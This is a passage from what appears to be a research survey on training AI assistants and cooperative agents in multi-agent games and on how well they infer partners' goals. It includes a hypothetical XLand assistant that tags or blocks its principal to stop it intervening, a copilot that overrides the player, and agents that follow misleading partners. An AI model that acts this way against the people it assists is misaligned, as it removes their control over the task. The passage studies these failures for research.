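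The researchers' own method, also called AssistanceZero, separates prediction from action. One part of its network predicts which type of block belongs in each cell of the finished house, and another predicts what the person will do next. A search program like AlphaZero's uses these predictions to simulate how the game might continue after different actions, and the rest of the network learns from the results. During training, the researchers give the network the correct plans as labels. Raileanu and colleagues' agents also had a part reserved for the partner's goal, but they had to infer that goal from the partner's moves.

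In 1,000 test episodes with new houses, the AssistanceZero assistant built 27% of the house. With its help, the simulated person needed 158 building actions instead of 200, and the pair completed 80% of the house, compared with 71% for the person alone. The assistant did equally well without search at test time, so its advantage over PPO came from training. A version without memory gave no measurable help.

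The result without memory suggests that the assistant relied on what it had seen earlier in the episode, but some of its help required little knowledge of the goal. Almost any house needs a foundation, and the assistant learned to dig one after the person had outlined it. Its response to corrections is better evidence of goal inference. When it had built the walls too high and the person broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant broke the others. The researchers could test goal inference more strictly by having the person start two different plans with the same moves, then checking when the assistant's actions began to differ.

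*Choosing a simulated person*

Training took far more episodes than real people could play, so the researchers needed a simulated person and tried eight. Two were reinforcement learners trained to build houses, like the principals in the 2021 proposal for XLand. These two predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast, completing about 80% of a house in three minutes, while real people completed 25%. When the researchers tested every assistant with every simulated person, the assistants trained with these two did worst.

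The most useful simulated people combined imitation with planning. The researchers recorded five people in 18 building sessions, trained a network to imitate them, and added a search that favoured moves that were human-like and productive. The version they chose completed 26% of a house in three minutes and 75% in ten, close to real people's 25% and 80%. This supports the objection to using only reinforcement learners as principals in XLand. It also suggests that fairly few recordings can help a lot, at least when everyone does the same kind of task.

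*Comparison with other training methods*

The researchers used this simulated person to compare AssistanceZero with two other ways of training an assistant. One assistant learned to predict a builder's next actions without seeing the plan and acted when it was confident, much like a code-completion program. The other started from the first assistant's network and learned to imitate an expert human assistant, which corresponds to the first stage of training a chatbot.

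| Assistant | Share of house built by the assistant | Building actions by the simulated person |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 245 |
| Predicts the builder's next actions | 2.3% | 240 |
| Imitates a human assistant | 2.9% | 241 |
| AssistanceZero | 26.0% | 179 |

The gap is large, but the imitator learned from recordings of only nine sessions with a human assistant. The researchers tried 540 combinations of training settings for it, but tuning cannot fully make up for so little data. They also did not train an assistant with a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show whether an assistance game works better than a reward model. They think people would struggle to judge single actions in this game, since over half are movements and it is hard to say whether stepping left was more helpful than stepping up.

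*The study with people*

Sixteen people then built houses with the assistants. Each person practised on one house, then built it four more times in random order: alone, with the imitator, with AssistanceZero and with an expert human player. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone.

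This is good evidence that an assistant trained entirely with simulated people can help real people with goals it has not seen before. However, the researchers assigned the goals and displayed them as transparent blueprints, so the participants did not have to decide what they wanted and could not change their minds halfway through, as people often do when building their own houses.

### A leader whose goal changes

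*ColorGrid* (2025) studies goals that change. Two agents, a leader and a follower, move around a 32-by-32 grid containing blocks in three colours, one of which is the goal. Collecting a block of the goal colour rewards both agents, and collecting any other block takes 1 point from each. The goal colour has about a 2% chance of changing at each step. In the version that tests goal inference, only the leader knows the current goal colour.

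The follower could do well by simply collecting whatever colour the leader collected last. Suppose the leader picked up a correct block ten steps ago. The chance that the goal has not changed since is 0.979¹⁰, or about 81%. If a correct block earns 1 and a wrong one loses 1, another block of the same colour is worth at least 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62 on average.

The researchers trained followers using independent PPO, in which each agent learns separately with the method that had failed in Minecraft. The leader was an already trained agent that no longer changed. What the followers learned depended on the average value of picking up a block at random:

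| Reward for a correct block | Average value of a random block | What the follower learned |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2/3 | To collect every block it came across |
| 2 | 0 | To collect the goal colour more often, with frequent mistakes |
| 1 | −1/3 | To collect nothing |

In the first case, the follower earned reward without watching the leader and never learned to be more selective. In the last, random exploration lost so much reward that the follower stopped collecting blocks before it could discover that the leader's choices were informative. The follower showed some sign of goal inference only in the middle case. A scripted follower that copied the leader's last colour did much better than all three trained followers, so the information was available and easy to use.

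As remedies, the researchers phased in the penalty for wrong blocks and also trained the follower to predict the goal colour. Together, these measures raised the final score from −1.0 to 48.8 when both agents could see the goal, but the follower did not have to infer anything in that experiment. When the goal was hidden, the researchers tried penalising closeness between the agents to make the follower explore, but it stopped collecting blocks once the penalty for wrong blocks was introduced. A follower first trained with full information did better than one trained from scratch, which suggests that it helps to learn how to act on a goal before learning to infer one.

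These results are preliminary, because the researchers ran many small experiments instead of repeating a few, and they trained each of the three followers in the table only once. Changing how often the goal switched barely changed the scores, so the changing goal was not the only obstacle. The problem in the last row of the table may still be common in assistance. When most possible interventions do harm, an agent that learns by trial and error may settle for doing nothing before it learns which ones help.

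### Helping without inferring the goal

Some researchers avoid goal inference altogether. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants to increase people's empowerment, which they define as

$$\mathcal{E}(s) = \max_{p(\vec a)} I(\vec A_T;\, S_T \mid s).$$

The term *I* is mutual information, which measures how much one can learn about the state *S_T* after *T* steps from the person's sequence of actions *A_T*. If each action always has the same outcome in a given state, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states the person can reach. Someone trapped in one cell of a grid has log₂ 1 = 0 bits of empowerment. If an assistant moves a block so that the person can reach eight cells, empowerment rises to log₂ 8 = 3 bits. The assistant does not need to know which of the eight cells the person wants.

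Du and colleagues compared this approach with goal inference in a grid where blocks trapped a simulated person. The person headed straight for a goal, and only the assistant could move the blocks. The table shows the share of 100 trials in which the person reached the goal.

| Assistant | Person starts in a corner | Person starts in the centre |
|---|---|---|
| Infers one of two goals, including the true one | 100% | 100% |
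| Infers one of two goals, neither of them the true one | 92% | 55% |
| Considers every cell a possible goal | 90% | 50% |
| Increases empowerment | 100% | 100% |

Goal inference was also faster when it had the right short list of possible goals. From the centre, the person needed 2.6 steps on average, compared with 4.8 when the assistant increased empowerment. Goal inference failed when the assistant put a block on top of the true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so neither made progress. This was partly a weakness of this inference method, since an assistant that understood why someone might wait beside a block could have moved it.

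The researchers also tested empowerment with 20 people playing Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft to a landing site between two flags. An AI copilot could override the player's controls but could not see where the site was. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained for empowerment and 50 with one trained without it. They landed successfully in 33% of rounds with the empowerment copilot and 17% with the other. The empowerment copilot kept the craft slower and steadier, which made it easier to steer.

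However, the copilots in both conditions also earned reward for successful landings at the site, so the empowerment copilot did not learn from empowerment alone. When the researchers gave empowerment too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered. Landing ends the craft's ability to go elsewhere, so a copilot that only preserves options has an incentive to prevent the landing the player wants. Calculating true empowerment was too slow for the game, so the researchers instead measured how widely the craft's possible end positions were spread.

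*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (2024) extends the approach to more complex worlds by measuring what it calls effective empowerment. This counts how much the person's *actual* choices affect the future, leaving out things the person could do but never does. For a single choice, it is

$$I(a_t^H;\, s^+ \mid s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(s^+ \mid s_t, a_t^H)}{P(s^+ \mid s_t)}\right],$$

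where *s⁺* is a later state. Suppose a person in a corridor turns left or right equally often, but a locked door means that both turns lead to the same room. The choice then has no effect on where the person ends up, and its effective empowerment is 0. If the assistant unlocks the door and each turn leads to a different room, it is 1 bit. But if the person always turned left, it would be 0 with the door locked or unlocked, since there would be no variation in the person's choices to measure.

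The paper proves a link between this measure and the reward people earn. If *J* is a person's average reward across many possible goals, then for a long enough time horizon

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where *β* measures how reliably the person chooses good actions. High effective empowerment therefore guarantees at least a certain average reward. The proof assumes that the person's possible goals are spread evenly over all states of the world and that the person could eventually reach any state. Real people's goals are not spread evenly, and the guarantee covers the average over goals, so it says little about someone who badly wants one particular thing.

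In Overcooked, where all the partners were simulated, the new method scored higher than Du and colleagues' on all three kitchen layouts. On the Cramped Room layout, it scored 91.3, compared with 5.1 for the older method, 39.2 for an assistant that inferred its partner's reward and 69.3 for one that acted at random. Since acting at random beat reward inference there, the comparison is better evidence about that implementation than about goal inference in general. In another kitchen, the empowerment assistant waited for its partner to put an onion in an empty pot and then added one itself, although a second pot was nearly full. It followed its partner's lead even when this was not the quickest way to make soup.

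A successor, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025), applies the idea to programming. It trains a language model to write only the next stretch of code that another language model predicts with high confidence. The assistant writes the routine parts and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer, without trying to infer what the program is for.

Empowerment can help people, but it is not the same as serving their goals. An assistant that serves a goal should change what it does when the goal changes, even if the person's range of options stays the same. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* gives an example where the two conflict: a couple decide to have a child, which leaves them with fewer choices of where to go on holiday. An assistant that maximised their options might try to stop them having the child. Empowerment therefore seems best suited to situations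 where the assistant cannot tell what people want and keeping their options open has few drawbacks. Where the assistant can reliably infer the goal, Du and colleagues' own results favour doing so.

### What the experiments leave untested

No published experiment appears to have added such assistants to XLand. XLand-MiniGrid, the open-source version, would first need a second player. The experiments in Minecraft and the smaller grid worlds show that parts of the idea can work, but they leave out three cases that an XLand version could cover.

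The AssistanceZero assistant that people tested had trained with one simulated person, and the followers in *ColorGrid* had one fixed leader. The study participants varied more, but they all had the same kind of task. XLand could provide more varied principals, since one trained network can play a principal with any of a vast number of goals, and agents from different generations would add different levels of skill. But these agents would still share a laboratory, a training method and a body, so giving them different goals would not guarantee that they pursued those goals in different ways.

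*Conflicting principals.* The same experiments paired one assistant with one principal. An assistant could instead earn a weighted sum of two principals' rewards,

$$r^{\text{assistant}} = w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2,$$

but somebody has to choose the weights, and equal weights are not always a sensible compromise. In XLand's hide and seek, exactly one player earns reward at every step, so *r₁ + r₂* is always 1. An assistant that weighted both players equally would earn the same whatever it did and would learn nothing.

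Empowerment raises the same question of whom to help. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) shows that an assistant that helps its user can reduce a bystander's control over the environment. The paper notes that earlier work on assistance without goal inference had mostly paired one assistant with one simulated user, while work on assistance games with several principals assumes that the assistant tries to serve them all. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes measuring each person's power by the range of goals they could attain and combining these measures using methods from social choice theory, the study of how to turn individual preferences into a collective decision. The designers' choice of formula determines whose loss of options counts for more.

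In the Minecraft study, people rated the AI below a human expert, and it built only about a quarter of the house, so there was little danger of its taking over. XLand could make the assistant more capable than its principal by pairing a skilled assistant with a principal from an early generation. Suppose the principal wants the yellow sphere on the grey floor but keeps knocking it off. The assistant earns the principal's reward whenever the sphere is in place, so it could gain by using its gadget to tag the principal and send it back to the start. If the principal's goal does not depend on where the principal is, the reward will not discourage this. The assistant would then be pursuing the goal because it was the principal's, while preventing the principal from intervening.

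Designers could penalize the assistant for tagging the principal, but a capable assistant might keep the principal away from the sphere in other ways, such as blocking a ramp. They could also reward the assistant for preserving the principal's empowerment, but would then have to decide how much of the principal's reward to sacrifice. Du and colleagues faced a similar choice in Lunar Lander, where too much weight on empowerment left the craft hovering.

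## Does what is learned with simulated partners carry over to new partners and to people?

An agent can work well with every partner it met in training and still fail with a new one. For example, an agent in a generated 3D world learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order. The agent followed this partner too, and kept following it as the penalties added up.

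### Following the wrong partner

The agent came from a DeepMind project on *cultural transmission*, the passing of knowledge from one individual to another. *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues, 2023) describes the project. Its environment, GoalCycle3D, builds tasks from a world, a game and a set of co-players, as XLand does. Each episode has at least four spheres placed among hills and obstacles, and a random order in which to visit them repeatedly. The agent gains 1 point for entering the correct next sphere and loses 1 for entering a wrong one. The first sphere it enters always earns 1 point, and the reverse of the correct order also counts as correct. The agent is not told the order. It can experiment, though with five spheres a random guess at the order has only a 1 in 12 chance of being right, or it can watch a scripted expert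 that knows the order.

In worlds with five spheres, Shah and colleagues paired the agent with an "anti-expert" that always went to a wrong sphere next. The agent scored far worse than a random policy. Its inputs included its past rewards, so it had enough information to detect that something was wrong.

The training reward could not have prevented this, because whenever an expert was present in training, the sphere it visited next was also the correct next sphere. Following the expert and seeking the correct order therefore earned the same reward. The expert also disappeared for parts of the training episodes, so the agent had to remember what it had seen. The reward still did not distinguish the two goals, because repeating what the expert had done also produced the correct order.

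Suppose an episode is long enough to visit ten spheres. An agent that always follows its partner earns 10 with an expert. With an anti-expert, it earns 1 for the first sphere and loses 1 for each of the other nine, a total of −8. A more cautious agent follows until its first penalty and then stands still. It also earns 10 with an expert, but with an anti-expert it ends on 1 − 1 = 0. If a fraction *q* of the training partners were anti-experts, the cautious agent's average advantage would be

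$$J_{\text{cautious}} - J_{\text{follow}} = q\,\big(0 - (-8)\big) = 8q.$$

In the actual training *q* was 0, so caution brought no advantage.

Shah and colleagues contrast this goal misgeneralisation with an ordinary loss of ability. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. With the anti-expert, it still moved skilfully around obstacles but went to the wrong spheres. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that the agent could not solve the task without an expert, but this inability does not explain why it kept incurring penalties, because it could have avoided them by standing still.

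In *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, the agent followed the bot when it switched to an incorrect route, even after the bot had shown it a correct one for 900 steps. In another test, the bot demonstrated an incorrect route and left, and the agent kept following that route alone.

### What the agent learned from the expert

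With reliable partners, the same agent transferred what it had learned rather well. Bhoopchand and colleagues measured this by comparing the agent's score with the expert present throughout (*A_full*), present for the first half of the episode (*A_half*) and absent (*A_solo*), all relative to the expert's own score *E*:

$$\text{CT} = \frac{(A_{\text{full}} + A_{\text{half}})/2 \;-\; A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

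An agent that ignores the expert scores about 0. An agent that earns nothing alone and follows the expert perfectly, but forgets everything when the expert leaves, scores (1 + ½)/2 = 0.75. If it remembered everything instead, it would score 1.

To test the agent with human demonstrators, the researchers recorded a team member who knew the correct order playing each task, then replayed the recordings as the expert. The agent had trained only with scripted bots, but it reached 0.85 in empty worlds with four spheres, according to the earlier version of the paper. It also kept a good score for several periods of 900 steps after the demonstrator had gone. With bots as experts, it could work out and remember the route even when the researchers added up to 30% random noise to the expert's movements, although it had never encountered such noise in training.

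The agent was clearly getting information from the expert. Each task has two correct directions, and the expert showed only one of them. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

However, the recordings all came from one person, a member of the research team, and a recording cannot react to what the agent does. Bhoopchand and colleagues could not tell whether the agent remembered a path through the world or the order of the spheres. They suggest moving the spheres as the expert leaves. An agent that had learned the order would adjust, and knowing the order would be closer to knowing the expert's goal. They found a neuron in the network that signalled whether an expert was present, but it did not indicate what the expert wanted.

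The training method may have made the agent more dependent on its partner. In a small, empty world, agents first learned to follow the expert, then to remember its route, and finally to test orders for themselves, at which point they outperformed the expert. In the main training, a program made the tasks harder when the CT measure rose above 0.85 and easier when it fell below 0.75, which kept the agent at the stage where it still needed an expert. An agent that could test orders for itself would have had an alternative to following a bad partner.

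Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training with noisy experts and with experts that have other objectives, so that the agent learns whom to copy. Shah and colleagues found that a similar remedy worked in CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. When the coin was always at the far right in training, the agent learned to run to the end of the level and typically ignored a coin placed elsewhere. Varying the coin's position within just the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to find it anywhere, but this remedy depends on the designers knowing what to vary.

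### Cooking with strangers

*Zero-shot coordination* means working well with a partner never met in training. Researchers study it mostly in Overcooked, a game in which two players put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook and deliver it on a plate. Both players earn a reward for each delivery. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) credits the research version of the game to Carroll and colleagues in 2019. In one of its kitchens, the players have to keep out of each other's way in a ring-shaped corridor. In another, passing onions across a counter in the middle is efficient, but it works only if the partner is there to take them.

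Agents trained by self-play tend to do badly with unfamiliar partners in cooperative games. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho and colleagues, 2025) explains why self-play works better in competitive games such as chess or Go. Each player in a competitive game gains by exploiting the other's weaknesses, so both keep meeting new strategies. In a cooperative game, once two copies of an agent have found an arrangement that works, neither gains by changing it alone, so they never learn what other pairs do.

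Their example is a small grid with two green cells. Both players lose 1 at every step and earn 3 for each step they spend on different green cells. Reaching the cells takes three steps, so over 100 steps a perfect pair earns −3 + 97 × 2 = 191. One self-play pair may settle on "red goes up, blue goes down" and another on the reverse. If both conventions are equally common, a red player and a blue player from different pairs will head for the same cell half the time, and they will lose 100 if neither gives way.

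The usual remedy is to train an agent with a varied population of partners. Jha and colleagues instead kept self-play and varied the world, moving the players' starting positions and the green cells in every episode. The two approaches maximise different averages:

$$J_{\text{partners}} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi'}\big[S(\pi', \pi, m)\big], \qquad J_{\text{worlds}} = \mathbb{E}_{m}\big[S(\pi, \pi, m)\big],$$

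where *S* is the score when the agent *π* plays with a partner in world *m*. In the first, the partner *π′* varies and the world stays the same. In the second, the world varies and the agent always plays with itself.

The agents trained on varied worlds had never seen the original grid, but they scored 0.931 on it with new partners, on a scale where a perfect response scores 0.955. They did better than agents trained on that grid with many partners. They also coped with 100 new arrangements, whereas the agents trained with many partners failed when the layout changed slightly. A convention such as "red goes up" is useless if the green cells may be left and right, but taking the cell that the partner isn't taking works in every arrangement.

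Jha and colleagues then built a generator that can produce up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ solvable Overcooked kitchens and trained each type of agent for 3 billion steps. In a study with people, the agents trained across kitchens scored higher than those trained with a population of partners, and participants rated them as better to cooperate with than any of the other agents. Jha and colleagues claim the higher scores only against population training, but the study is still good evidence that training in varied environments can help an agent cooperate with people whose behaviour it has never seen.

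Such an agent may not have become any better at reading its partner, though. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *OvercookedV2* that agents fail with strangers in Overcooked largely because an unfamiliar partner leads them into situations they never met in training. They added such situations to the training and concluded that the original game is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. Training across a vast number of kitchens also exposes an agent to many more situations, which may be why Jha and colleagues' agents improved. Gessler and colleagues designed a new version of the game in which covering all the situations is not enough. It includes tasks where partners have to agree during play on a way to communicate.

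Neither version of the explanation addresses hidden goals. Everyone in Overcooked wants to deliver soup, so a new partner's goal is familiar even though its habits are not.

### Varying the worlds and varying the partners

In *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, McKee, Leibo and colleagues (2022) tested the effects of varying both the worlds and the population of agents in four games: Overcooked, capture the flag, a traffic game in which eight players try not to collide, and an apple-picking game in which picking too many apples stops them from growing back. To vary the worlds, they trained agents on 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 generated levels and tested them on 100 new ones. In all four games, agents trained on more levels did better on the new levels, but tended to do slightly worse on the levels they had trained on.

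Varying the partners had less consistent effects. McKee and colleagues trained populations of one to eight agents, and up to 16 in capture the flag. They measured a population's variety as roughly the chance that two of its members would choose different actions in the same situation. Larger populations were generally more varied, but training in a more varied population improved performance in only some of the games.

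This measure records differences in behaviour, whatever their cause. Two cooks who both want to deliver soup count as varied if they take different routes around the kitchen, and two players who want different spheres count as similar for as long as they walk the same way. A population could therefore score highly without giving an agent any practice at telling goals apart.

World and partner variety can also interact, so that a level is hard only with a particular opponent. MAESTRO, a method that Samvelyan (2024) presents in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, deals with this by choosing the two together. It applies to two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The method keeps a population of opponents and, for each of them, a store of levels on which the learner has high *regret*, meaning that it earns much less than it could have. It then trains the learner on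 the pairs with the highest regret. An invented example shows why choosing the level and the opponent separately can miss these pairs:

| Learner's regret | Level 1 | Level 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent A | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |
| Opponent B | 0 | 8 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 6.5 | |

Opponent A and level 2 have the highest averages, but together they give a regret of only 5. The learner has most to gain from opponent B on level 2. Samvelyan also found, in a laser-tag game and a car-racing game, that the opponent and level with the highest averages were not the pair with the highest regret.

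Choosing training environments by regret may not suit cooperation as well. *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) compared ways of choosing among 6,000 generated Overcooked kitchens and tested the agents on five new layouts with a simulated human partner. Choosing kitchens by the team's reward worked better than choosing by regret. The comparison used only three training runs, and the partner was a program fitted to human data, so the result is suggestive at most.

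As with the agents that had favourite landmarks, variety helped in these experiments when it broke the habit an agent relied on. In the grid with two green cells, the habit was tied to places, so moving the cells broke it. In GoalCycle3D, the terrain, the obstacles, the order of the spheres, the expert's speed and how often it vanished all varied. None of this could break the agent's habit of trusting its partner, because the expert was always right. For the same reason, an assistant trained in XLand would need variety in its principals' goals, however many worlds it had seen.

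### Why people are harder to read than trained agents

Even with many different goals in training, an assistant that learns to read simulated principals may misread people. Behaviour reveals a goal only to an observer who assumes something about how the actor chooses, an argument that Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann made in 2018. The Boltzmann formula from the opening section shows why. Suppose Red can step towards the purple sphere or away from it, and let *d* be how much better the step towards it is for Red's goal. Red then steps towards it with probability

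$$P(\text{towards}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}.$$

Only the ratio *d/T* affects what Red does, so two quite different characters can behave identically:

| What Red wants | How Red chooses | *d* | *T* | P(towards) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To reach the purple sphere | Usually takes the better step | 1.39 | 1 | 0.8 |
| To avoid the purple sphere | Usually takes the worse step | −1.39 | −1 | 0.8 |

A negative temperature describes someone who systematically acts against their own interests. Watching Red for longer cannot show whether Red wants the sphere or wants to avoid it and is acting against its own interests, because both descriptions give the same probability for every step. An assistant can predict Red's next move without knowing which is true, but it needs to know in order to help. It should bring the sphere closer if Red wants it and take it away if Red wants to avoid it.

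Most observers would dismiss the second description as far-fetched, but they can do so only because they already believe that people usually act in their own interests. Less extreme cases are harder to dismiss. With *d* = 2.77 and *T* = 2, Red again steps towards the sphere with probability 0.8, but now it cares twice as much and chooses more erratically. The difference would matter if an assistant had to decide between Red's wishes and another player's.

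Assuming that somebody chooses perfectly still may not identify the goal. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns to book flights from a user's past choices. In one of these, the user, Alice, took a direct night flight at a cost of 7. The alternatives were a night flight with one stop at a cost of 4 and a day flight with one stop at a cost of 8. Alice dislikes cost, stops and night flights, with weights of −1, −5 and −3. The assistant could also explain her choice with weights of 1, −5 and 2, as though she enjoyed paying more and flying at night:

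| Flight | Value to Alice | Value according to the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, night, cost 7 | −10 | 9 |
| One stop, night, cost 4 | −12 | 1 |
| One stop, day, cost 8 | −13 | 3 |

Both sets of weights rank the chosen flight first. But if Alice next has to choose between a cheap direct flight by day and an expensive direct flight at night, the assistant will book the wrong one. More examples of her choices would help distinguish the two sets of weights, but not the two descriptions of Red.

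Trained agents fit the usual assumptions about rationality better than people do, because reinforcement learning makes actions that lead to more reward more likely. People forget things, act on false beliefs and change their minds about what they want, so an observer trained only on other trained agents can misjudge how likely a person with a given goal is to take each action. The Minecraft assistant that helped real people partly avoided this problem by training with a builder that imitated people.

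### Predicting which goal an agent carries into a new world

A trained agent's goal can also be hard to know, because the goal it pursues in a new world may differ from the one it was rewarded for. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict that goal from an agent's training history. They trained agents to reach an object of a certain colour and shape, such as a red cross, in generated mazes. Some agents trained on only one object, and others on one and then another. They then placed each agent in new mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs.

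The agents had largely consistent preferences between objects they had never had to choose between, although nothing in training required this. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the agents' choices were Boltzmann-rational. The scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.73% of held-out pairs. So these agents behave approximately as the standard model assumes, even in unfamiliar situations.

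The preferences depended on all of an agent's training. An object's shape generally affected them more than its colour did. Features of the first goal kept some of their value after training on the second. If the two goals shared a feature, that feature gained value, and the second goal's new feature gained less than it otherwise would have.

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model that gives each feature a value and adds up the values for each object. Training on an object raises its total until it reaches a fixed level *v\**. If all features are equally easy to learn, the new values are

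$$w' = w + \frac{v^* - \phi \cdot w}{\lVert \phi \rVert^2}\,\phi,$$

where *w* lists the current values and *φ* marks which features the object has. Suppose *v\** is 4 and all values start at 0. Training on a red cross gives "red" and "cross" a value of 2 each. If the next goal is a red diamond, "red" already supplies 2 of the 4 points, and the two features share the remaining 2. The agent ends up valuing red at 3, cross at 2 and diamond at 1. Offered a black cross and a black diamond, it should prefer the cross, although its latest training rewarded it for reaching a diamond.

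The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. When fitted only to agents with one stage of training, it predicted the preferences of agents with two stages. However, a version that ignored the order of the stages predicted them almost as well, so the model may not yet describe the effect of order correctly. Brown and Young used one type of network, one training method and one training run for each agent, and the preference for shape is probably due to that type of network.

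These mazes contained no other agents, and every goal was a visible object, so the study gives no direct evidence about whether an agent will carry "do what my partner wants" into a new world. That goal differs in kind from "red" or "cross" because the object it refers to changes with the partner, and an agent has to infer it before it can act. In the model, an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, which may not hold for such a goal.

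If the pattern extends to other agents, training assistants in stages could make goal misgeneralisation more likely. An agent that first learned to put spheres on orange floors and then trained with principals who often wanted the same thing could earn much of its reward by pursuing its old goal, so it would have less incentive to learn the new goal of helping principals get what they want.

Brown and Young's method could test this with a partner agent in the maze. In training, the partner would always head for a red cross, and the learner would earn reward for reaching the same object. In the test, the partner would head for a blue ring instead, with a red cross elsewhere in the maze. Researchers could then vary how often the partner's target changed during training and measure how much variety the learner needs before it goes to the ring in the test. As in GoalCycle3D, the learner might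 reach the ring just by following its partner, so a further test would have to hide the partner after its first few steps and move the ring.

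## What do language models learn from multi-agent games?

The agents described so far began training with no concept of a partner, a promise or a lie. Before a language model such as the one behind ChatGPT plays any game, developers train it on a vast amount of human writing (*pretraining*), much of it about people who want things, make promises and deceive one another. The model already learns what a goal is from this writing, so developers need to know what games add to its knowledge and whether they damage it.

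Games can teach a model to cooperate when doing so increases its own reward, but this is different from serving a partner's goal. In Chandra and colleagues' terms, even a very cooperative player can give its partner's reward a weight ρ of zero.

### How well language models infer goals

*MuMA-ToM* (Shi, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models understand what two people in a simulated household want from each other. It has 225 scenes, told partly in video and partly in text, and 900 questions with three possible answers each. In one scene, Kevin is looking for a magazine and Jessica sends him to a cabinet that doesn't contain it. She was hindering him if she knew where the magazine was, but she may have been trying to help if she was mistaken.

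A third of the questions ask what someone believes about the world, a third ask whether someone is helping, hindering or acting independently, and a third ask what one person thinks the other wants. The same behaviour can fit several combinations of these, so each question specifies two and asks for the third. This gives every question a clear answer, but an assistant in a real household would have to work out all three at once.

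On this test, language models now come fairly close to people. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered 85.45% of the questions correctly, compared with 93.5% for people. It reached 94.56% with the paper's method, which keeps a separate record of what each character has seen and heard. The score depends heavily on the set-up. In *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, 2026), GPT-5.4 scored 75.67% when given the scenes as text only, and asking it to check each answer for contradictions lowered this to 68.44%.

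Models can do worse when they have to act than when they answer questions about others' beliefs. On the hard tasks in *EnactToM*, none of the seven models tested completed any task in all three attempts. This result partly reflects the benchmark's design, because the program that wrote these tasks worked from examples that were mostly tasks current models had failed. On the standard tasks, the gap reversed for Gemini-Pro, which completed 39.2% of the tasks but correctly answered only 27.5% of the belief questions. OpenAI's o3 still did better on the questions (34.2%) than on the tasks (12.5%). The benchmark mainly tests whether models understand what their partners know, and to a lesser extent what they want.

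Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, explicitly instructed models to help or mislead a partner. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward and had ten rounds to influence the other's choice through movement, gaze, facial expression and speech. Most models didn't signal consistently, and when signals were present, the partners failed to act on them. The researchers tested only open models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the result provides little evidence about larger ones.

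### Plain game training made models greedy

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models on three games in which each player gains by acting selfishly, but both do worse if they both do so. One was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with its name removed and its moves relabelled A and B so that the models could not simply recall advice about it. In another, Split No-Comm, two players divided hats, books and balls, and both players knew what each item was worth to the other.

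The third game, Trust-and-Split, added private information and conversation. In each round, both players receive a hidden rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand values each of ten coins at 10 points, and the other values them at 1. Each player sends one message, and then both ask for a number of coins, *p₁* and *p₂*. Player *i* receives

$$x_i = \frac{10\,p_i}{\max(10,\ p_1 + p_2)}$$

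coins, so the players get what they asked for if there are enough coins and a proportional share if there are not. They see each other's hands and requests before the next round.

The best arrangement for both is to tell the truth and let whoever values the coins more take them all. If each player has the winning hand half the time, the average points per round are as follows, with the row player's first:

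| | Partner shares | Partner always asks for all ten |
|---|---|---|
| **Player shares** | 50, 50 | 25, 52.5 |
| **Player always asks for all ten** | 52.5, 25 | 27.5, 27.5 |

Whatever the partner does, a player who is greedy instead of sharing gains only 2.5 points per round and lowers the partner's score by 25. If the player's reward also included the partner's points, weighted by ρ, sharing would be better whenever ρ is above 0.1, because 25ρ would then exceed 2.5.

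The researchers first used plain multi-agent reinforcement learning with self-play, in which each player learns only from its own points. For each action, the training program compared the points the player earned afterward with the average in other games that had the same random draws. It then made better-than-average actions more likely.

After training, models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families all ended up with the greedy payoff in all three games. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, training made them less cooperative than they had been at the start. In Trust-and-Split, they truthfully told each other which hand they held, which was the information they needed to cooperate, but they still learned to ask for all the coins.

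This agrees with what Weis and colleagues found when each learner trained only against another learner. Playing against stored earlier versions of the model made no noticeable difference, which suggests that a variety of earlier versions isn't a substitute for partners that play by different rules.

Piche and colleagues also rewarded each player with the sum of both players' points, which sets ρ to 1. Models trained this way earned the maximum with each other in Trust-and-Split. But they kept sharing with partners who never shared back, so greedy models exploited them easily.

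### How Advantage Alignment changes the update

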